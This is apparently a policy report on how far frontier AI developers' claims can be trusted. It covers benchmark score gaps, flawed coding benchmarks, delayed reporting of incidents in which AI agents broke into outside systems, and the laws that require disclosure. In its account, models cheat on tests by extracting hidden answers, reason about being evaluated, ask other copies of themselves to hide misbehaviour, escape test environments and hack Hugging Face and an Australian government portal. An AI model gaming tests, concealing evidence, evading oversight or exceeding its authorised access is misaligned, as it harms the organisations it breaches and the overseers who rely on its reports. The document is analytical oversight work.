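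Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was less defensive when he left the company. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was on bad terms with Meta's management by then, but his account fits the evidence LMArena had published. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score.

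OpenAI's o3 model showed a similar gap, but the explanation was better. In December 2024 an early version called o3-preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and 88% with more computing power. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it didn't offer the same computing power per question. It also said that o3-preview's training data had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

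OpenAI had also claimed in December that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the released model scored lower when Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, tested it. Epoch AI conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it hadn't communicated clearly enough about its own relationship with OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark and could see the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set.

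In these cases the published score made the product look better than it was, which is mostly a problem for customers. A safety regulator should worry about results that understate what a developer's models can do. With enough computing power, o3-preview could do things that the released o3 couldn't, so anyone who tested only the released model would have underestimated what OpenAI had in-house. A developer could also test an early, weaker version for its safety report and then release or use a stronger one.

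### Honest disagreement about a score

A single model can get very different scores without anyone misrepresenting anything. To distinguish honest differences from misrepresentation, reviewers can check whether the developer or tester gave enough detail for someone else to see why the scores differ.

ARC Prize did this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another:

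- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories instead of cutting them off.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the Standard harness.

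OpenAI had argued two months earlier that the Standard harness understated its models' abilities because it discarded their reasoning after every move. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could retain its reasoning and compress its history. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it is reasonable because customers use the model with those features switched on.

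The trouble started when many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without a warning. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

A regulator comparing two companies' models should probably use the Standard harness. But it should use the higher score to judge how dangerous a model could be, because a criminal or a spy will use whichever set-up works best. A safety report that gave only the lower score would badly mislead readers about that danger, even though the score was accurate.

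### What to do with a model that cheats

METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, found it even harder to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it slipped code that revealed hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

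METR got three estimates, depending on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement. Besides the cheating, another problem was that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

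The usual method may not be the best choice for a regulator. A model that steals the answer has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which matters a lot for security, even though it hasn't shown that it can do the task. None of the three figures measures that skill directly.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator can therefore depend on the developer's scores when its own test stops working.

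OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication and could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. This candour makes the post more useful because readers can see how far to trust it.

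### Flawed tests

SWE-bench shows how a test can push scores in both directions at once. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in its cleaned-up version, choosing ones that its o3 model didn't reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sets out, 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One task required a function with a specific name that the instructions never mentioned.
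- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions hadn't asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

This comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, on which a model could write working code and still fail. The leading score was then 80.9%, so flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of the remaining failures.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The bad tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, and nobody knows the net effect. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

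OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An independent audit, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. The auditor raised the problem with the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

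If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore means the model passed some broken tasks. Some tests may have accepted incomplete fixes. On other tasks, the model may have remembered the answer.

OpenAI looks fairly honest here, since it exposed flaws in one benchmark it had helped build and in another it had recommended. It also acknowledged that bad tests can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer makes that a model is safe enough. But a company could use real flaws as an excuse to drop a test just as its competitors pull ahead or its own model approaches a threshold. Reporting results from both the old and new tests for a while would make this harder.

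### When a model recognises the test

Tests of behaviour have a further problem, because a model may behave well only when it can tell that someone is testing it.

When OpenAI launched Astra, it called the model its most aligned, meaning the one that best does what people intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

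The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result from a different test. It reported on 28 September 2026 that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be true, since a model can become less prone to one kind of misbehavior and more prone to another.

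OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks and created fake identities, although the system card described them, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in alarming readers. Still, an official who read only the announcement would have formed too favorable a view of the model. The change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

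The caution is justified even for a model that behaves the same everywhere. If a model has no failures in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. It would take around 300 clean trials to lower that limit to 1%.

Running more tests doesn't help if the model can detect them. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 20% of hard tasks unless it detects a test, in which case it never does. If it detects 80% of tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 4%. If its successor detects 95%, the measured rate falls to 1%. The developer would sincerely report a large improvement, although the new model breaks its rules just as often as the old one in real use.

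Some current models reason about the tests they are given. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment when it tested Sol. The Astra system card has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. This reasoning makes a good score weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave worse. The developer may not know any better than the regulator how much weaker the evidence is.

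METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported the model's cheating and concealment, which suggests that it would also catch worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, because the model might have learned to hide them. In one incident OpenAI reported, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing cannot establish whether a model has become safer or only better at evading monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

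## Late and missing reports of dangerous incidents

If an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers during a test, the developer may be the only one who can find out. The affected organisation needs to be told quickly, because it can't fix a security hole it doesn't know about. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got into outside systems without permission, and the known dates show that these incidents were reported slowly.

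| Case | Event | Developer learned | Affected party told | Public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
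| OpenAI model posts private test results online | By about 11 May | – | – | 20 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | – | – | By late September | – |

A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts cited below.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected the attack and stopped it. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20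 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

A reporting deadline would hardly have helped here, since OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. But it had received warnings for weeks:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside the research network. On-call staff investigated and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
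- On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline and tightened some controls.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or see how much it mattered. It admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Some of its employees knew about important parts of the problem well before 20 July, so the table's use of that date slightly favors OpenAI.

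OpenAI did promptly report the software flaw that the agents had used. It told the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, a day after the second alert. Security teams have a well-established routine for reporting software flaws, but much less practice in warning outsiders about an AI agent's behaviour.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, either in that statement or in its July updates. OpenAI called the findings preliminary and later published those dates itself. Still, anyone who read only the July statement could easily have thought that the company had acted on the first sign of trouble.

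### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in part of Australia. The model had trouble finding the answer in published statistics and broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

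OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

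The agency therefore learned of the breach 83 days after it happened (84 counting from 18 June, the US date). OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, then knew for 29 days without telling the agency.

The Australian government then added to the delay. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the security hole and took the portal offline on 15 September, but rated the incident's impact "low". On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, according to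 Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

OpenAI attributed its four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. The email it eventually sent was still wrong on at least one point. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a ministerial briefing on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company's account of the breach, as given in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

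OpenAI told the public a lot about the Hugging Face attack during those four weeks. It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, two weeks after documenting the Medicare breach. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review didn't cover the Medicare breach.

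### The Australian inquiry

An Australian parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's head, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected organisations. He said the company had learned that it was better to tell them early, even with partial information.

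A committee member asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is plausible and explains the choice of mailbox, but not the 29-day delay.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This was probably the hearing's most important admission, because it means the government's knowledge of the breach depended on OpenAI's choice to disclose it.

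### Other cases

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The oldest case was at least three months old by then. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

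The evidence on Google is more limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions that Google's Gemini model hacked several systems. The Ukrainian outlet bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that the incident happened during a cybersecurity test in May and affected three companies.

In OpenAI's other case, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI took the model down, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. That was a responsible reaction, but the company apparently waited at least ten weeks to tell the public. In the meantime, it celebrated the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning the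 misbehaviour. If OpenAI knew about the incident by then, the announcement was misleading by omission.

### Not knowing and not telling

A developer that doesn't know about a breach needs better monitoring. One that knows and stays silent needs a legal duty to report. The Medicare dates give a rough idea of what each remedy would have achieved:

| Change | Days from breach to warning |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
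| A duty to report within three days of discovery | 57 |
| Monitoring that finds the breach within a day, followed by the same 29-day wait | 30 |
| Both | 4 |

Monitoring would have saved about twice as much time as the duty to report. Four days may also be realistic. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had let it warn New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

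The two remedies can conflict. If the deadline runs from discovery, a developer can avoid having to report breaches by not looking for them. Looking is also expensive. OpenAI said in early October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of old data, and by then it had notified more than 100 organisations. A competitor that skipped such a review would save the money and appear to have a better record. A reporting law should therefore also require monitoring, or have the deadline run from when a reasonably careful developer would have found the breach.

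### What the law requires

No US federal law aimed at AI developers requires them to report dangerous behaviour by their models, as CNA explained in September 2026. Existing reporting duties come from state and EU laws, and from rules written for ordinary data breaches.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", mostly defined by death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a law enforcement or public safety authority |
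| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident", such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
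| US state data-breach laws | Exposure of certain kinds of personal information | Varies by state | The people affected and sometimes regulators |
| US securities rule | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges material to its investors | Four business days after that judgment | The public, through a company filing |

The Medicare breach probably triggered none of the American reporting duties. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had accessed personal records. The securities rule applies only to listed companies, and OpenAI was privately held. Even for a listed developer, the rule mainly covers incidents that threaten the company's own systems or information, so it is poorly suited to attacks by the company's agents on someone else.

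The Hugging Face attack was much more serious, but according to Mackenzie Arnold, a specialist in AI law, it seemingly wouldn't have been reportable under the California, New York or Illinois laws either. Transformer quotes his complaint that the reporting threshold is so high that "almost nothing qualifies".

One could argue against Arnold's reading, because California's definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to tamper with their records to hide cheating, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than deception. But a regulator would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

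The EU's code comes closer to covering such an attack, because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But the model that drove the attack was meant only for internal use, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such models.

Even if all these AI laws had applied, Australia might not have learned of the incident through them. California's law requires developers to report to a state office but does not separately require them to tell the organisation that the model broke into.

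### Alarming behaviour in testing

CNA concludes that a developer may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour in testing unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific duty. Most of these rules are meant to compensate or warn people already harmed. They don't cover a model that escapes its test environment without doing damage, although a safety regulator would want to know about it.

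A decent reason not to make every failed test reportable is that a regulator would struggle to find the important ones. In cyber tests, for example, developers switch off safeguards and ask a model to hack things, so bad behaviour is expected. In California, a single AI science adviser reviews the developers' regular summaries of internal risks.

A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model enters a system without permission or escapes the environment meant to contain it, even if no one is harmed. That would cover every case in the first table but exclude failures that stay inside the test.

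US senators were considering at least two proposals in September. One bill would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, so some incidents would be reported before they caused harm. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions, but that evidence wouldn't necessarily include reports of particular incidents.

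Australia was further along by December, but it had no reporting duty yet either. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government planned AI safety legislation for 2027. It published the recommendations but not the findings, so Australians still can't read the review's full account of what went wrong.

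### What a foreign government loses

The most immediate harm from a late report is that the problem goes unfixed for longer. The Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach, and anyone else who found the same vulnerability could have used it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is even roughly right, a month's delay gives an attacker who finds a vulnerability ample time to exploit it.

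A late warning also makes it harder to work out who was responsible. For several days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. A government in that position might suspect a hostile state, especially if the target were a military network. The developer could clear up the misunderstanding with one message, but only if it knew what its agents had done.

Governments also negotiate with developers without knowing relevant facts. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman about a week before OpenAI's email arrived. Marles evidently didn't know about the breach at the time, and it isn't clear whether Altman did.

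The planned US–China incident channel would face the same delays. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website and US officials learned of it as late as they did in the Medicare case, their warning would arrive nearly 12 weeks late even if they sent it within the hour. Chinese officials who had found the breach earlier would have to decide whether the US government had been hiding it.

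### Does punishment discourage disclosure?

OpenAI faced an angry prime minister and tough questioning in parliament after it reported a breach that Australia might never have found. Other developers may decide they are better off not reporting breaches, and a law that added heavy fines could make them more tempted to stay silent.

The objection holds if the law punishes the incident and its concealment about equally. Suppose a developer expects to lose 10 if it reports a breach and sees a 5% chance of being caught if it doesn't. If it considers only money, it will report only if the penalty for concealment is above 200. A regulator can encourage reporting by raising that penalty, raising the chance of discovery, or reducing the loss from reporting. If the regulator halves that loss to 5, a penalty just above 100 is enough.

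Australia seems to be combining these approaches. It plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently, while companies that report in time are expected to get some protection. The protection shouldn't be complete, because a developer that could escape all consequences by reporting quickly would have less reason to prevent breaches. The protection could reasonably cover honest mistakes in a first report, since a company that fears punishment for an error will want to spend weeks checking before it reports.

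The law can do little about embarrassment, but a duty to report that applies to every developer might reduce it, because a single report would look less unusual. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said this would set "clear expectations", whereas the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary disclosures.

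## Checking what developers declare

Requiring developers to report incidents gives officials more statements, but someone still has to check whether they are true. That could be a prosecutor, an outside auditor, an evaluator working inside the company, or an employee who decides to speak up. Each sees different evidence and depends on someone different for money.

| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays | What it can miss | After a bad finding |
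|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Whatever a subpoena or lawsuit extracts, usually after the event | Taxpayers or plaintiffs | Falsehoods nobody suspects | Fines, damages or a court order |
| Independent audit | The documents, tests and staff that the audit's terms cover | Usually the developer | Anything outside the terms | A report, sometimes only to the board |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily work, including unreleased models, as far as access goes | The developer, unless a state or a common fund does | Work on systems the evaluator can't open | Depends on the contract |
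| Whistleblower | Whatever the employee's job reveals | The employee, who risks a career | Secrets that few people share | An investigation, if the recipient acts |

California calls its approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the governor. Developers know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, according to Ziosi.

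SB 53, California's 2025 law, relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they declare. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, a California State Assembly analysis notes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on media reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

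### Fines for false statements

SB 53 prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its safety framework. Neither ban covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. In the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the ban on false statements about risk applies to every frontier developer, but the fines apply only to large ones. A rich start-up with no revenue would therefore face no fine under SB 53 for breaking that ban.

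The EU's AI Act deals mainly with what developers tell the regulator. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" matters because developers mislead more often by omission than by lying. Good faith is a weaker defence in the EU, because a provider can be sincere and still negligent.

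| Rule | What it forbids | Maximum penalty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework | $1 million per violation | The state's Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Misleading statements in reports to the regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The state's Attorney General |
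| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to the Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
| US securities law | Misleading investors about something that would matter to them | Varies; can include prison | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors and investors |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each breach of it | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

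A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If delaying a model by a month to add safeguards would cost $100 million in sales, a single Californian fine wouldn't change the decision of a company that considers only money, even if the state were certain to catch it. But California's statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might find several in one misleading document. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations.

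The SEC can act when a developer misleads investors. Listed companies have to report important events, but those reports often contain little about AI risks. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 of these reports that concerned AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time, so they didn't have to file any. Strauss and colleagues blame a 2012 law that made it easier for companies to raise large sums without public reporting.

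Even private companies can't legally lie to their investors. In April 2025 the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with raising more than $42 million through false claims about its AI. According to the SEC, contract workers had been completing the app's purchases by hand. But investors mostly want to know whether a product works and will sell, so a false statement about testing a model for biological weapons risks might have little effect on the share price even if it mattered enormously to the public.

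The FTC protects customers from deception. In 2025 it acted against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when tests had found it 53% accurate on general text. A misleading claim about how safely a developer runs its internal tests is harder for the FTC to act against, because it would have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' choices.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The investigation was industry-wide at that stage and far from a finding that any company had deceived anyone. The FTC can also demand detailed information about business practices without accusing a company of wrongdoing, as it did with providers of companion chatbots in September 2025.

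### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

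The complaint's caption cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

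During the investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But the state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively and that the state is singling it out over a problem every major lab has found.

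Other plaintiffs are using similar laws. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). That law normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear hasn't happened. Florida sued OpenAI in June under several laws, including one on deceptive practices, and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

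These cases could establish that safety assurances have legal consequences. But they're a slow way to check a particular claim, since a developer may release several models before a court decides whether it misled people about an earlier one.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

SB 53 also makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own safety framework. The first public dispute about this began within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model that the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

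The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported. Its argument had three steps:

1. The framework requires special safeguards for a model with High cyber risk, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.
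2. OpenAI rated the model High but didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.
3. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so OpenAI violated it.

OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model has both High cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

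This reply has some weaknesses. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also explained its reading of the framework in the safety report published with the model, when it could have clarified the framework beforehand. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project itself, OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of that report that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

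Several outside readers sided with the accusers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, though Encode had sponsored SB 53 and so is not neutral. The AI commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the wording was clear.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't comment on investigations, or even confirm or deny that one existed. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

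If a court took up the case, good faith might not protect OpenAI. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers what a developer says but doesn't mention failure to follow the developer's framework, which is a separate violation. The court would have to interpret an unclear promise written by the defendant.

The Midas Project made a related accusation in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which each new model should get a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports the group's claim that OpenAI had published no such tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra.

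OpenAI rejected this accusation too. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

A law that penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments encourages them to commit to less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher reports that the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

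xAI set itself a clearer test and then interpreted it narrowly. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later the company released a programming model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### When two records disagree

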